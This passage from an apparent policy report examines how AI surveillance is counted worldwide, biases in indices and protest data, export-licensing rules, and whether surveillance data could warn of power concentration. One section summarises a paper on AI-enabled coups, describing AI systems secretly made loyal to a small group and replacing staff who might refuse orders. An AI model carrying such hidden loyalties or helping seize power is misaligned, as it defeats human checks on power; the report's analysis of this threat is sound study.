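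The gap also rests on few countries. Feldstein's table lists 20 of 39 advanced democracies and 10 of 27 closed autocracies, with the totals inferred from his percentages. Listing four more closed autocracies would have closed the gap, and he left out eight countries, including Turkmenistan, for lack of verifiable evidence. If every country in the two classes had the same chance of being listed, a gap this large would still appear about one time in four.

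### What protest research shows about the press

Measuring a detection rate requires a better list to check against, and no such list exists for AI surveillance. Political scientists have come closer to having one for protests, which participants, bystanders, activists and journalists all record.

Göbel and Steinhardt (2022), in *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy*, compared different sources' coverage of 3,107 protests in Guangzhou, Shanghai and Chongqing between January 2014 and May 2016. Social media posts covered 93 percent of the protests, dissident websites 9 percent, international news 3 percent and domestic news 1.3 percent. English-language international news, on which many worldwide datasets rely, covered 25 protests, or 0.8 percent. The social media posts came from a blog on which two activists collected eyewitness accounts from across China until their arrest in 2016.

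The true coverage must be lower still, because some protests will have escaped every source. Göbel and Steinhardt also chose large, well-connected cities, where the press should do best. They set their result for domestic news beside earlier studies from other places:

| Place and period | News sources | Share of protests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss cities, 1960s to 1990s | Four newspapers | 80% |
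| A US state capital, 1990s | Two newspapers | 46% |
| Minsk, during the transition from communism | Domestic news | 38% |
| Washington, 1982 and 1991 | Two newspapers and three television channels | 13% and 7% |
| Three Chinese cities, 2014 to 2016 | Domestic news | 1.3% |

Coverage in China was far below the rest, which fits the expectation that censorship lowers detection. But coverage in Washington was also well below coverage in Minsk, probably because demonstrations in Washington are so constant that editors have little reason to report each one. Press freedom is therefore only one influence on detection, and a researcher could not infer a country's detection rate from its democracy score.

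Coverage also depends on a protest's size and aims. Protests with at least 500 participants had about 14 times the odds of appearing in international news. Social media, the best source overall, captured only 16 of the 59 protests that challenged the regime, which Göbel and Steinhardt attribute to censorship. If surveillance follows the same pattern, a city-wide camera project will be reported much more readily than a small unit that tracks dissidents.

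A source that records more events across most of a country can still miss more than other sources do in its most closed parts. Dollbaum (2021), in *Protest Event Analysis Under Conditions of Limited Press Freedom*, compared lists of protests in Russia from March 2007 to March 2012. A dataset built from three international news agencies had 1,152 events, while two activist websites had 4,497 and 5,593. The difference is partly because the agency dataset left out non-political protests and those with fewer than 25 people. In the North Caucasus, however, the agencies often recorded more. In 2011 they had 32 protests there, against eight and four on the activist sites. Activists could hardly organise in such a repressive region, while one of the agencies translated local news.

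In the third study, *Anonymous Online Survey Detection (and Journalist Verification) of Political Violence, Social Unrest*, Shaver, Loomis and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in Bangladesh and Pakistan who had reached a dormant website by accident, for instance by mistyping an address. Respondents reported 15,227 incidents of violence, unrest and abuse. Local journalists investigated 1,668 of them and confirmed between 25 and 37 percent in Bangladesh and about 55 percent in Pakistan. They seldom found signs that the other reports were false, and more often lacked enough detail to check them.

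Shaver and colleagues then checked whether ACLED, the manually coded conflict database, included the confirmed incidents of political violence and unrest. It was missing about 87 percent of those in Bangladesh and 88 percent of those in Pakistan. The journalists also listed incidents they had learned about through their ordinary work, and ACLED was missing 70 percent of these in Bangladesh and 46 percent in Pakistan. Many incidents are therefore missing even though a journalist knew about them, because no outlet published them or the database did not pick them up. Others are missing because no journalist heard of them. More reporters would help with these, but not necessarily with the incidents that journalists already know about.

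### Why the protest figures do not transfer

The 3 percent coverage of Chinese protests by international news does not justify multiplying the number of recorded surveillance systems by 33, mainly because the AIGS Index counts countries and needs only one documented system to list one. The index could therefore miss most systems and still list most of the countries that have many of them. If each system had a 3 percent chance of reaching the press, independently of the others, a country with five systems would have a 14 percent chance of being listed, one with 30 systems would have a 60 percent chance, and one with 100 would have a 95 percent chance.

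Camera networks are also more likely than protests to be reported eventually, because they last longer. A protest may be over by evening, and if no reporter comes, the chance to cover it is gone. If a camera network stays up for years and has a 10 percent chance of being reported each year, it has a 57 percent chance of being reported within eight years.

Companies that sell surveillance systems may advertise them even in countries where journalists cannot work. The 2019 index includes Laos and Tajikistan, both closed autocracies, with Huawei as the only named supplier. Vendor publicity could raise detection in closed countries well above what the protest studies suggest, but only for systems that a company wants to show off. Software that a security agency builds for itself has no vendor to publicize it, and the agency, unlike protesters, does not want to be noticed.

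The protest studies are therefore good evidence that detection can differ greatly between places. This makes the third row of the table of assumptions plausible, but the percentages for that row cannot be taken from these studies.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists have a way to estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the whole population they caught the first time. Lists of countries can be used in the same way:

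N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of countries on both.

Suppose one researcher finds AI surveillance in 90 countries by searching the press, another finds it in 60 by examining customs records, and 45 countries are on both lists. The first researcher found 45 of the second's 60, or 75 percent. If the press search also found 75 percent of all countries with AI surveillance, the total is 120. Together the researchers found 105 countries, which leaves an estimated 15 that neither found.

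The calculation works only if appearing on one list makes a country no more likely to appear on the other. Lists drawn from the same newspapers violate this assumption. Suppose there are really 120 countries and the lists still have 90 and 60 names, but 55 names match because both researchers searched the press. The formula now gives an estimate of 98. The two lists together name 95 countries, so the search looks almost complete even though it has missed 25. If the second researcher copied all 60 names from the first list, the estimate would be 90 and no countries would appear to be missing.

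Göbel and Steinhardt had this problem with one of their dissident websites. They left it out of the comparison because 96 percent of its events came from the blog that supplied their social media data, so counting it separately would have treated one source as two.

Two researchers can produce the same error without sharing any documents, because some places are easier for everyone to observe. In a hypothetical set of 200 cities with AI surveillance, 100 are in open countries and 100 in closed ones. Each researcher independently finds 90 percent of the open cities and 30 percent of the closed ones. Each list then has 120 cities, 90 of which appear on both, and the formula gives 120 × 120 ÷ 90 = 160 instead of 200. Applying the formula to each group separately corrects the error here, since 90 × 90 ÷ 81 and 30 × 30 ÷ 9 both equal 100. But the estimate for the closed group then depends on only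 nine matches, and with six it would have been 150.

Dollbaum's data allow a trial with real lists. For the Perm region, he compared a list from a large media archive with the two activist websites, one liberal and one left-wing, and treated entries with the same date as the same protest. The three lists contain 221 protests between them. Applied to each pair, the formula gives:

| Pair of lists for Perm | Matches | Estimated total |
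|---|---|---|
| Media archive and left-wing site | 76 | 242 |
| Liberal site and left-wing site | 13 | 415 |
| Media archive and liberal site | 16 | 430 |

All three estimates are for the same protests, so at least one must be badly wrong. The lowest comes from the pair with the most matches, perhaps because the media and the left-wing site followed the same kinds of protest. In Tyumen, another region, the same pair gives the highest estimate, 491, while the others give 303 and 354. Matching by date alone also overstates the overlap, as Dollbaum warns, and so lowers all these estimates. A researcher with only one pair of lists could not have seen how unreliable the estimate was.

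Existing surveillance lists are a poor basis for the method because they aren't independent. Of the countries Freedom House studied, it found Chinese AI surveillance in 18, and Feldstein's 2019 table includes 41, with 16 on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of about 46, only three more than the 43 on at least one list. But Feldstein had read Freedom House's report, and both teams used public sources. If he would have found only 12 of the 16 shared countries without that report, his list would have had 37 countries and the estimate would be about 56. The other obvious candidates are no better, since Beraja and colleagues began with Feldstein's bibliography and CSIS used his index as a source for its own count.

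A useful second list would have to come from evidence that does not pass through the press, such as customs records, network scans for a particular platform, or leaked customer files. The Geedge leak is independent in this sense, but it identifies only four foreign customers, and their systems were mostly for filtering. With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate how strongly pairs of lists depend on each other. Adding lists will not reveal systems that had no chance of appearing on any of them, and closed states may have many such systems.

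### A ceiling on the count and growing scrutiny

A yes-or-no index becomes less informative as a technology spreads. Once every country has some AI surveillance, the share of countries recorded as having it equals the detection rate. Any difference in that share between democracies and autocracies would then reflect only how well researchers can detect surveillance in each.

The index may already be fairly close to that point. If 80 percent of the 179 countries in the 2022 edition had a system, again an assumption, the true total would be 143. Researchers could then add 46 correct entries to the 97 on the list even if no new government adopted the technology. Real growth in listed countries, however, would not change the index's count. Hong Kong has been on the list since 2019, so expanding SmartView to 60,000 cameras will not raise the count.

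The ceiling can also create a false impression that one group is catching up. If 90 percent of democracies have a system, their share can rise by only 10 points, however many cameras they install, while a group that starts at 50 percent can rise by 50. Counting cameras or searches would remove the ceiling, but those figures are likely to be harder to find, since a government that admits to having a system may still refuse to disclose its size.

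Growing scrutiny makes AI surveillance appear to spread faster than it does. Even constant scrutiny has this effect in an index that never removes a country. If every country in a fixed set already had a system, and each had a 15 percent chance of being reported every year, the index would contain 39 percent of them after three years and 62 percent after six, an increase of about 60 percent without any new adoption.

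Event counts can rise and fall with media attention. When protests against election fraud spread across Russia in late 2011, news agencies recorded far more protests outside Moscow and St Petersburg. Dollbaum found that some of this increase was real, because the median size of regional protests in one activist dataset doubled from 100 to 200 people. The rest may reflect editors' new interest in the provinces. Counts can also drop when attention fades. After Bangladesh's 2024 election, ACLED recorded far fewer politically motivated attacks on property, while Shaver and colleagues' respondents kept reporting many such attacks for months.

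The compilers of a surveillance index can partly correct for reporting bias if they record how they searched. They could repeat the 2019 search on a random sample of countries, using the same languages, hours and types of source, and see how much the total changes. They could also record when each contract was signed and when it first became public. If only half of older contracts became public within two years of signing, the known contracts from two years ago are probably about half of those that will eventually become public, and the share for newer contracts is lower. This correction assumes that delays stay similar, and it cannot account for contracts that remain secret.

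### Do democracies or autocracies use more?

The best-known findings on regime type seem to contradict each other, but they can all be true because each has a different denominator. Most of the users in Feldstein's 2022 data are democracies, and mature democracies make more deals in Beraja and colleagues' data. Yet Beraja and colleagues also conclude that autocracies lean towards surveillance AI.

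In 2022, Feldstein counted 52 democracies among the 97 countries using AI surveillance, or 54 percent of users. Calculating the share of democracies and of autocracies that use it requires the total number of each. *Dictatorships advancing globally*, the University of Gothenburg's summary of V-Dem's data, gives 34 liberal democracies in 2021, and a reprint (2022) on the news site Phys.org gives 30 closed autocracies. The remaining 115 countries are electoral democracies or electoral autocracies. If these split about evenly, roughly 57 percent of democracies and 51 percent of autocracies were recorded users. The 2019 table, grouped in the same way, gives 45 and 39 percent, so the gap was about six points in both editions.

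Readers can use the same totals to check any chart that breaks the 2022 data down by regime type. The 2022 index has detailed entries only for the 97 countries with documented systems, so whoever draws the chart has to add the other 82. A chart based on fewer than 34 liberal democracies or 30 closed autocracies omits some countries, most likely those without an entry, and its percentages will be too high. For example, if 12 closed autocracies had documented systems, the correct share would be 40 percent, but a chart that included only 20 closed autocracies would show 60 percent.

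Feldstein also changed how he classified countries. In 2019 he averaged three democracy scores and set his own cut-offs, while in 2022 he used V-Dem's classes. This change could explain why democracies appear to have fallen from 60 to 54 percent of users, so the fall need not mean that autocracies were adopting faster. India, Ivory Coast, Malaysia, the Philippines, Serbia and Singapore were democracies in the 2019 table and autocracies in the 2022 essay, while Armenia moved the other way. Using the 2022 classes for these seven alone lowers the 2019 figure to 53 percent. Some of these countries had become less democratic in the meantime, but none of the seven changes involves a new surveillance system.

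AI surveillance was recorded in 66 percent of Feldstein's 67 "swing states", the weak democracies and mixed regimes, compared with 47 percent of the other 112 countries. Swing states may actually adopt more of it, or they may have both active security agencies and a press free enough to report on them. Feldstein also used his own judgement to choose the group, so he may have been more likely to include countries whose surveillance was well documented.

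Deals measure something else. Breaking down Beraja and colleagues' averages for the hundred largest economies by supplier shows where the democracies' lead comes from:

| Supplier's country | Deals per mature democracy | Deals per autocracy or weak democracy |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All others | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

About nine tenths of the democracies' lead comes from suppliers outside China and the United States. In a dataset limited to Chinese companies, autocracies would lead instead, which helps explain why research on Chinese exports often associates the technology with autocracies. The averages also hide large differences within each group, particularly among the democracies, where a few countries probably account for many of the deals.

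The lean towards surveillance AI is measured relative to other purchases. Suppose a rich democracy makes 200 high-technology purchases, including 18 of surveillance AI, and a poorer autocracy makes 60, including eight of surveillance AI. The democracy buys more than twice as much surveillance AI, but surveillance AI makes up 9 percent of its purchases, compared with 13 percent of the autocracy's. Beraja and colleagues compare the likelihood of any trade rather than amounts, but the same logic applies. They estimate a small lean, between 2.4 and 3.3 percentage points depending on which other factors they account for.

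Reporting bias could explain the 2019 gap in adoption more easily than the gap in deals. The adoption gap would disappear if the detection rate in closed autocracies were about 73 percent of the rate in advanced democracies, which is easy to believe. The gap in deals would disappear only if a deal in an autocracy or weak democracy were less than half as likely to enter the data as one in a mature democracy. A bias that strong is possible, given the protest studies. Wealth explains part of the gap in deals whether or not reporting is biased.

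The likely direction of the error is less clear for autocracies' lean towards surveillance AI. The estimate is too low if companies announce a smaller share of their sales to autocracies than to democracies, and too high if they announce a larger share. Either error could matter because the lean is only about three points, so it is much weaker evidence about what autocracies want than the finding that both kinds of government buy the technology.

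## What export controls need from surveillance data

An export licence is a government's permission to sell a controlled product abroad. The officials who decide whether to grant one need to know what a particular police force would do with a particular product, rather than whether autocracies in general tend to adopt surveillance AI. Country indices and lists of past deals provide little information about how a specific buyer would use a product.

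### How a licensing decision works

Most products need no export licence, so officials first check whether the item is on a government list of controlled goods. A company that exports a listed item to a restricted destination must apply for a licence whoever the buyer is. The buyer and the intended use then determine only whether officials grant it, according to *Significant New U.S. Person and Other Export Controls Proposed*, a guide by the law firm Akin. Under an end-user control, a company needs a licence because of who the buyer is. Catch-all rules apply to unlisted products when someone has reason to think the buyer will misuse them.

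The same equipment can carry very different risks under different laws. *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption* (Peterson and Hoffman, 2022) points out that Valenciennes does not use all the features of the cameras Huawei gave it, because French law bans real-time facial recognition. A city without such a law could use them all. Legal protections can also be removed after a sale. Myanmar's army removed protections against warrantless surveillance when it took power in 2021, and an export official who had relied on them to approve a sale a year earlier could not have recalled the equipment.

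EU law sets several standards of evidence. An exporter must notify the authorities if it is "aware" that a buyer intends to misuse an unlisted product, which means positive knowledge, not just a possible risk. The authorities can require a licence on the weaker ground that the product "may be" intended for misuse. Hughes Hubbard's *EU Commission Publishes New Guidelines on Scope of Catch-All Controls* adds that national laws may require a licence on suspicion alone.

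Officials then assess the application using the EU's criteria for arms exports, which call for refusal if there is a "clear risk" of internal repression. But the dual-use regulation only requires them to take those criteria into account, a weakness that Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) criticises. Nobody has defined "clear risk" as a probability, so two governments could reach opposite decisions on the same facts.

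### The main rules and what they cover

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 governments to control exports of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. China is not a member. In 2013, members expanded the control list to include intrusion software, which breaks into phones and computers, and systems that monitor internet traffic on a national scale. The list does not include facial recognition or video analytics, which is software that searches footage for people, objects or behaviour. Adding them would be difficult. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, thought in 2024 that political divisions made even a control on phone-tracking services unlikely in the near future.

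The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation makes the Wassenaar entries binding on its 27 members. Article 5 adds a catch-all for unlisted products "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" using data from information and telecommunication systems. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) interpret this to mean covert surveillance must have been the product's main purpose, though not its only possible use.

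Under the guidelines, cameras that film public spaces fall outside the catch-all. Facial recognition that analyses stored video could fall within it, and so could a system that combines cameras with AI. Human Rights Watch lists video surveillance among the products the catch-all might cover, but that is correct only for these combined systems.

The word "covert" is the main obstacle. SIPRI doubts that facial recognition could qualify as covert when its cameras are in plain view. Under the guidelines, however, surveillance in public can count as covert if the operator uses the data for purposes that the people filmed don't know about. A camera that residents think monitors traffic might therefore qualify once police use it to trace protesters. This is hard to reconcile with the "specially designed" requirement, which depends on what the manufacturer intended, not on what the buyer does.

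Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has this catch-all, according to Akin's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*. The United States relies on a crime-control list, which includes equipment such as fingerprint analysers, and on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Officials generally approve crime-control exports unless there is civil disorder in the destination country or a risk that the buyer will violate human rights. Since October 2020 they have also considered human rights when licensing goods controlled for other reasons.

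By July 2024, the US government had put 103 organisations on the Entity List for human rights reasons, according to a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii and SenseTime have been on the list since 2019. Listing restricts what Americans can sell to these companies, but it does not stop the companies from selling cameras to police forces in other countries.

The proposed rule would have added facial recognition designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning to the crime-control list, while exempting systems that only unlock a phone or a car. It would also have required a licence to sell any item on the main US control list to police and security services in countries under an American arms embargo or on the list of state sponsors of terrorism. In an earlier consultation, 11 of the 22 responses favoured controls on buyers and uses over controls on products.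 Exporters warned that product lists would restrict too many harmless sales and soon go out of date.

The US government has still not adopted the proposal. In August 2026, Senator Wyden's office published a letter in which six members of Congress from both parties complained that companies could still export facial recognition to security agencies in countries such as China and Russia. In 2025, the Commerce Department withdrew a planned change to the crime-control list (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*), but it is unclear whether that was the facial recognition proposal.

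The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in 2021, and it produced a voluntary code of conduct in 2023. Governments that sign the code promise to consider human rights when they license exports. The code has no product list, so national law still determines whether a sale needs a licence.

| Rule | Facial recognition | Video analytics |
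|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Not listed | Not listed |
| EU control list | Not listed | Not listed |
| EU catch-all (Article 5) | Possibly, if designed mainly for covert surveillance | Possibly, as part of a whole system; cameras alone are excluded |
| US crime-control list | Proposed in 2024, not adopted by August 2026 | Not in the 2024 proposal unless it recognises faces |
| US Entity List | Depends on the buyer, not the product | Depends on the buyer, not the product |
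| Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative | No product list | No product list |

### An application from Sorvana

Suppose that in December 2026 a European company wants to sell video analytics to the police in Sorvana, the invented port city. An operator would enter a photograph, and the software would list everywhere the city's 700 cameras had recorded that face in the past 30 days. The tender's stated purpose is to find wanted and missing people.

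The software is on no control list, so officials must decide whether Article 5 applies. It searches stored footage, which counts in favour, but the cameras are visible, which counts against. Then an official finds a brochure in which the company promises that police can follow a target "without alerting them". The guidelines treat such marketing as a warning sign, and it is also evidence of what the designers intended. If officials decide that the software is not a cyber-surveillance item, Article 5 can't stop the sale, regardless of what Sorvana's police have done.

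Assume they decide that it is covered and ask the company to apply for a licence. They could then consult each kind of surveillance data:

| Evidence | What officials learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| AIGS Index | The country has facial recognition somewhere | Whether this police force has it |
| Expert scores | The government monitors political posts more closely than it did five years ago | Anything about cameras |
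| Deal records | A foreign contractor sold Sorvana a camera system in 2021 | Whether the system works |
| Network scan | A police internet address has a login page for a recognition platform | Who is on the watchlist |
| Draft contract | Interior ministry staff will also have accounts | How they will use them |
| Court file | The ministry put the organisers of a dock strike on the watchlist | Whether it has done this before |

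The index and the expert scores describe the country, so they can justify asking more questions about a sale but not refusing it. A rule that blocked every country in the 2019 index would have stopped sales to Denmark but allowed sales to Turkmenistan. Deal records and scans can show which questions to ask the company, such as whether its software would connect to the existing watchlist.

The draft contract reveals a second end user, the ministry, which an official who checked only the police would have missed. The court file matters most because it shows the same ministry using a similar tool against strike organisers, which would give officials good grounds for refusal. They could instead approve the sale on condition that the ministry gets no accounts, but they would need Sorvana's own access logs to check compliance.

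Without the court file, they would probably approve the application. The file exists only because one of the organisers found a lawyer and a court that would hear the case. In a country without independent courts, the ministry could have done the same thing and the application would raise fewer concerns.

### What licensing statistics disclose

Exporters must apply to governments, so governments have a record of surveillance exports that does not depend on journalists or company publicity. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), companies made 320 applications in 2024 to export cyber-surveillance items from the EU to 71 destinations. Governments approved 293 and refused 13, so about 96 percent of the decisions were approvals. The other 14 may have been withdrawn or still pending at the end of the year.

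This approval rate does not prove that officials are lenient, because companies that expect a refusal may not apply, and a licensing office may discourage companies from submitting bad applications. The rate also excludes products that companies exported without a licence because they thought they did not need one.

The statistics contain almost nothing on AI surveillance. Telecommunications interception systems accounted for 233 applications, communication monitoring software for 46 and intrusion software for 18. If each application covered one type of item, that leaves only 23 for everything else, including any facial recognition that came under the catch-all. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports no applications for forensic or investigative tools. Customs records can't supply the missing data because they have no code for AI.

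The report also lists items and destinations separately. Suppose a country reports two applications for intrusion software and one for interception equipment, with Norway, Ghana and Vietnam as the destinations and one refusal. A reader cannot tell which destinations the intrusion software was for or which destination the refusal applied to.

The European Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies sell these products that publishing more detail might identify them. That is a real concern for a country with one exporter, but a single EU-wide table of items by destination would hide which member state each sale came from while still showing where intrusion software was going. The UK government's *Strategic export controls* (2026) already provides statistics at country level.

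Human Rights Watch asked all 27 EU governments for the figures they had sent to Brussels. Seven supplied them, and eight licensing authorities replied that they had no such exports to report. The rest, which included five of the largest exporters (France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain), refused or, in one case, did not answer.

Human Rights Watch could sometimes use the replies to work out what the official tables don't show. In 2023, Poland received export licence applications only for telecommunications interception systems and refused none. Rwanda was among the destinations, so Poland must have licensed interception systems for export there. The Polish ministry said it had checked for human rights risks and found none, although Rwandan authorities had used Pegasus spyware against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017.

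Bulgaria's data were less precise. They show that in 2022 it licensed intrusion software, interception systems or both for Azerbaijan. *Looking the Other Way* describes these as exports, but a month later Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) acknowledged that the licences do not show whether anything was shipped. Counts that treat licences as deals could therefore include some that fell through.

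A country that reports no export licences may still have exported surveillance technology. Sweden reported no applications or licences for 2023, yet commercial trade data show that the Swedish company MSAB has exported tools that extract data from locked phones to India every year since 2023. Sweden's licensing authority said that such tools may fall outside the definition because they are not specially designed for covert surveillance, and that it withholds some information from the Commission for secrecy reasons.

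### Have controls changed sales?

There seems to be no good estimate of how many surveillance sales export controls have prevented. Peterson and Hoffman concluded in 2022 that supply chains were too opaque to tell how well the controls were working, and the licensing statistics published since then don't help much. EU refusals of cyber-surveillance exports fell from 20 in 2023 to 13 in 2024, and approvals fell from 330 to 293. Refusals may have fallen because companies stopped proposing risky sales or because officials became more lenient. A drop of seven could also easily be due to chance.

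The catch-all had probably had little effect by late 2024. SIPRI found that governments and companies had made limited use of it, probably because exporters did not understand how to apply it. The guidelines came out only in October 2024.

There is better evidence that buyers can find other suppliers. After the Canadian company Sandvine left Pakistan, Geedge took over the national firewall with Chinese technology in 2023, although Sandvine's departure is not known to have followed a refused licence. Myanmar is a closer test of export controls, because the EU restricts exports of certain surveillance equipment to the country under its sanctions, and the junta still obtained Geedge's system from China.

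Alternative suppliers of AI surveillance are even easier to find. Peterson and Hoffman name suppliers in China, the United States, Israel, Russia, Sweden, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and report that Chinese companies have offered equipment in Latin America at a discount or free. Refusing an export can still have some effect when the buyer finds another seller, because the replacement may arrive two years later or work less well.

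Evidence on resale is weaker. Amnesty International traced Sandvine shipments through intermediaries, but this does not show that anyone diverted the equipment unlawfully. The American lawmakers write that spyware and surveillance companies often hide who their clients are. They want these companies to swear to their American suppliers that they do not serve security agencies outside a list of trusted countries. Software is especially hard to trace because a buyer can pass on a copy without shipping anything.

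Beraja and colleagues' dataset of surveillance AI deals could help with some of this, but it ends in 2021, and the EU regulation took effect only that September. The dataset covers the two years after the United States listed Hikvision and Dahua, so a researcher could compare their foreign deals before and after the listing with those of Chinese companies that were not listed. But the pandemic began a few months after the listing, and the comparison would be reliable only if it affected both groups similarly. Top10VPN's 2021 scan can't show the listing's effect either, because many of the Hikvision networks it found may predate the listing.

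### Refusing early or waiting for proof

How much evidence officials should demand depends on which mistake they consider worse. Suppose they think that allowing a system that the buyer then misuses is four times as bad as refusing a harmless sale. If p is the probability of misuse, they should refuse when:

4 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above 20 percent. The threshold rises if another company might supply a substitute. If there is a 75 percent chance that another company would supply an equally harmful system, refusal prevents only a quarter of the expected harm, and officials should refuse only when p is above 50 percent. A government may reject this reasoning because it does not want its own companies to take part in repression, even if others would. That position is consistent, but it does not assume that refusals reduce surveillance.

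Poor data can make officials misjudge p, and the errors tend to favour secretive governments. Two police forces might each have a 25 percent chance of misusing a system. In the first country, a newspaper has exposed an officer who searched for a former girlfriend, so officials put the risk at 40 percent. In the second, nobody can publish such a story, and officials put the risk at 10 percent. If they refuse exports when the risk is above 20 percent, they will refuse the country with the free press and approve the other. Governments that want the equipment would also learn that hiding abuses helps them get it.

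Officials could avoid some of this by making the buyer provide the missing information. They could require a police force to submit its legal rules, watchlist criteria and a sample of its access logs before the seller receives a licence. The members of Congress propose a broader version, in which Americans would need a licence to do business with security agencies in any country not on the trusted list. This would not penalise a country for having journalists who report on cameras, but it would still depend on judgements about each country's human rights record, which can also rest on reputation.

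Assessing export licence applications by buyer instead of by country looks manageable. The US government expected its 2024 proposal to add fewer than 200 applications, and EU countries received only 320 for cyber-surveillance items in 2024. Those numbers would rise if the rules clearly covered facial recognition, but probably not enough to force officials to decide by country.

The argument against waiting for proof is that it usually comes too late. The leaked Geedge files, for example, became public about three years after the company began its pilot in Myanmar. Officials deciding during that time whether to license a similar system for Myanmar would not have had the best evidence about the buyer.

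Evidence that arrives after a sale is more useful if governments also control the support that follows it. Surveillance software needs updates, repairs and trained staff, so an installed system can become less effective if its supplier loses the licence to provide them. The 2024 American proposal would have required a licence to provide such support to security agencies that the government had named. Without such a rule, American companies can still legally provide support services to security agencies in China, according to the lawmakers' letter.

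## Surveillance data as an early warning of AI-enabled power concentration

An early-warning system would have to assess every government in the world every year and flag those where a small group is about to escape the control of courts, elections and other checks. Surveillance data could help only if surveillance is linked to that outcome, and researchers disagree about how closely the two are related.

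### How surveillance might concentrate power

When a leader tries to escape those checks, opponents may organise before the leader can stop them, and police officers, soldiers and officials may refuse orders, resign or talk to a journalist.

Sania and colleagues cite reports from past protesters in Moscow that police arrested them shortly before large public holidays, when nobody had yet planned a demonstration. The authorities had apparently used Sfera, the metro's facial recognition payment system, to prevent protest as well as to punish it.

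*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) addresses the second problem and argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, but that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that person. The leaders of an AI project could secretly make its systems loyal to themselves, or keep the systems' most powerful abilities in planning, persuasion and cyberattack for their own use.

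Surveillance data would reveal little about AI-enabled power concentration. A list of cameras or contracts would not show a hidden loyalty in an AI model, so even a perfect dataset would miss a coup that began inside an AI company. The closest evidence on using AI to replace reluctant staff comes from Lavender, an Israeli military system that recommends people in Gaza as targets. The military says analysts check each target against international law and its own rules. Investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues describe analysts spending only 20 seconds confirming that a target was male, which kept them in the process but gave them little chance to object. However, this evidence comes from a war, not from a leader taking control of a state.

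The main counter-argument is that a tool's effects depend on institutions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated access to AI does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone predicting it must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. Those means worked in Amsterdam, where the city tested SlimmeCheck, a program for detecting welfare fraud, found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and dismantled it after a series of audits. Carter and Carter's results for Huawei's projects also suggest that institutions matter, since online repression grew in autocracies but not consistently in democracies. Some systems also work too badly to help anyone hold power.

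But officials have formally dismantled only one of Sania and colleagues' six systems, SlimmeCheck, and checks on executive power can disappear faster than surveillance systems. In V-Dem's annual *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) estimate that legislative constraints on the US president lost a third of their value in 2025 alone.

The value of surveillance data as an early warning depends on whether abuse of surveillance technology comes before or after a decline in political liberties. Feldstein reports a strong relationship between restrictions on political liberties and subsequent abuse of surveillance technology. If the restrictions usually come first, surveillance data would be a poor guide to when a decline will start, though they might still indicate how much a government could do with its power once the decline was under way.

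### Early signs and late ones

A warning sign is early if it appears while a court, a parliament, the press or the government's own staff can still stop power from being concentrated. Myanmar's internet gateway was a late sign, because Geedge's pilot began in June 2022, after the army had taken power in 2021.

To serve as an early warning, a sign also has to become public before the event it would warn of. Suppose an interior ministry gains direct access to a city's cameras in March 2025, a new law ends judicial review of the ministry's orders in September 2026, and a journalist obtains the access agreement in January 2027. In hindsight, the access was an early sign because it came 18 months before the law, but outsiders couldn't have used it as a warning because they learned of it four months after the law.

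The scores that researchers use to date democratic decline also lag behind events. Nord and colleagues list a country as "autocratizing" only after its score falls far enough to rule out noise in the data, and then back-date the start. They counted 44 such countries in 2025, ten of them newly identified, and warn that the total for that year may still rise. V-Dem partly compensates for this delay with a watchlist of countries that seem close to a new decline. According to Democracy Without Borders, the 2026 list includes Bulgaria, Namibia and Portugal.

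A warning that arrives three years into a decline may be of little use, because the time to respond can be short. Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have already become autocracies. That count excludes democracies whose decline has stopped, so it probably makes breakdown look more likely than it is.

### Five candidate indicators

Nobody appears to have tested whether any surveillance indicator changes before power is concentrated. Sania and colleagues' comparison of six systems is a good source of candidate indicators but can't serve as that test. They chose the systems partly because enough information about them existed in English, and they looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, leaving features that restrain such practices to later work. Their cases show that a feature can accompany abuse, but not how often the same feature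 is harmless.

**Purchases after unrest** are the only candidate indicator with worldwide statistical support, which comes from Beraja and colleagues' finding on Chinese exports to autocracies and weak democracies. But such purchases are too common to be a useful warning. Three of the six systems Sania and colleagues studied followed a security crisis, including Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States. The indicator would also have missed Sfera, which began as a payment system.

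**Merged databases** look more promising. To trace a particular protester, police need records that link a face to a name and address. Sfera draws on passport, public service and local administration records, and the platform in Xinjiang also uses records of second-hand car sales. Engineers have to plan these connections, so a tender may mention them years before anyone misuses them. In Sorvana, the invented port city, the 2021 contract would probably have specified the link to the identity register, five years before the ministry searched for strike organisers. But governments also merge databases to pay benefits or collect taxes, so a narrower indicator would be police gaining access to records that another agency collected for a different purpose.

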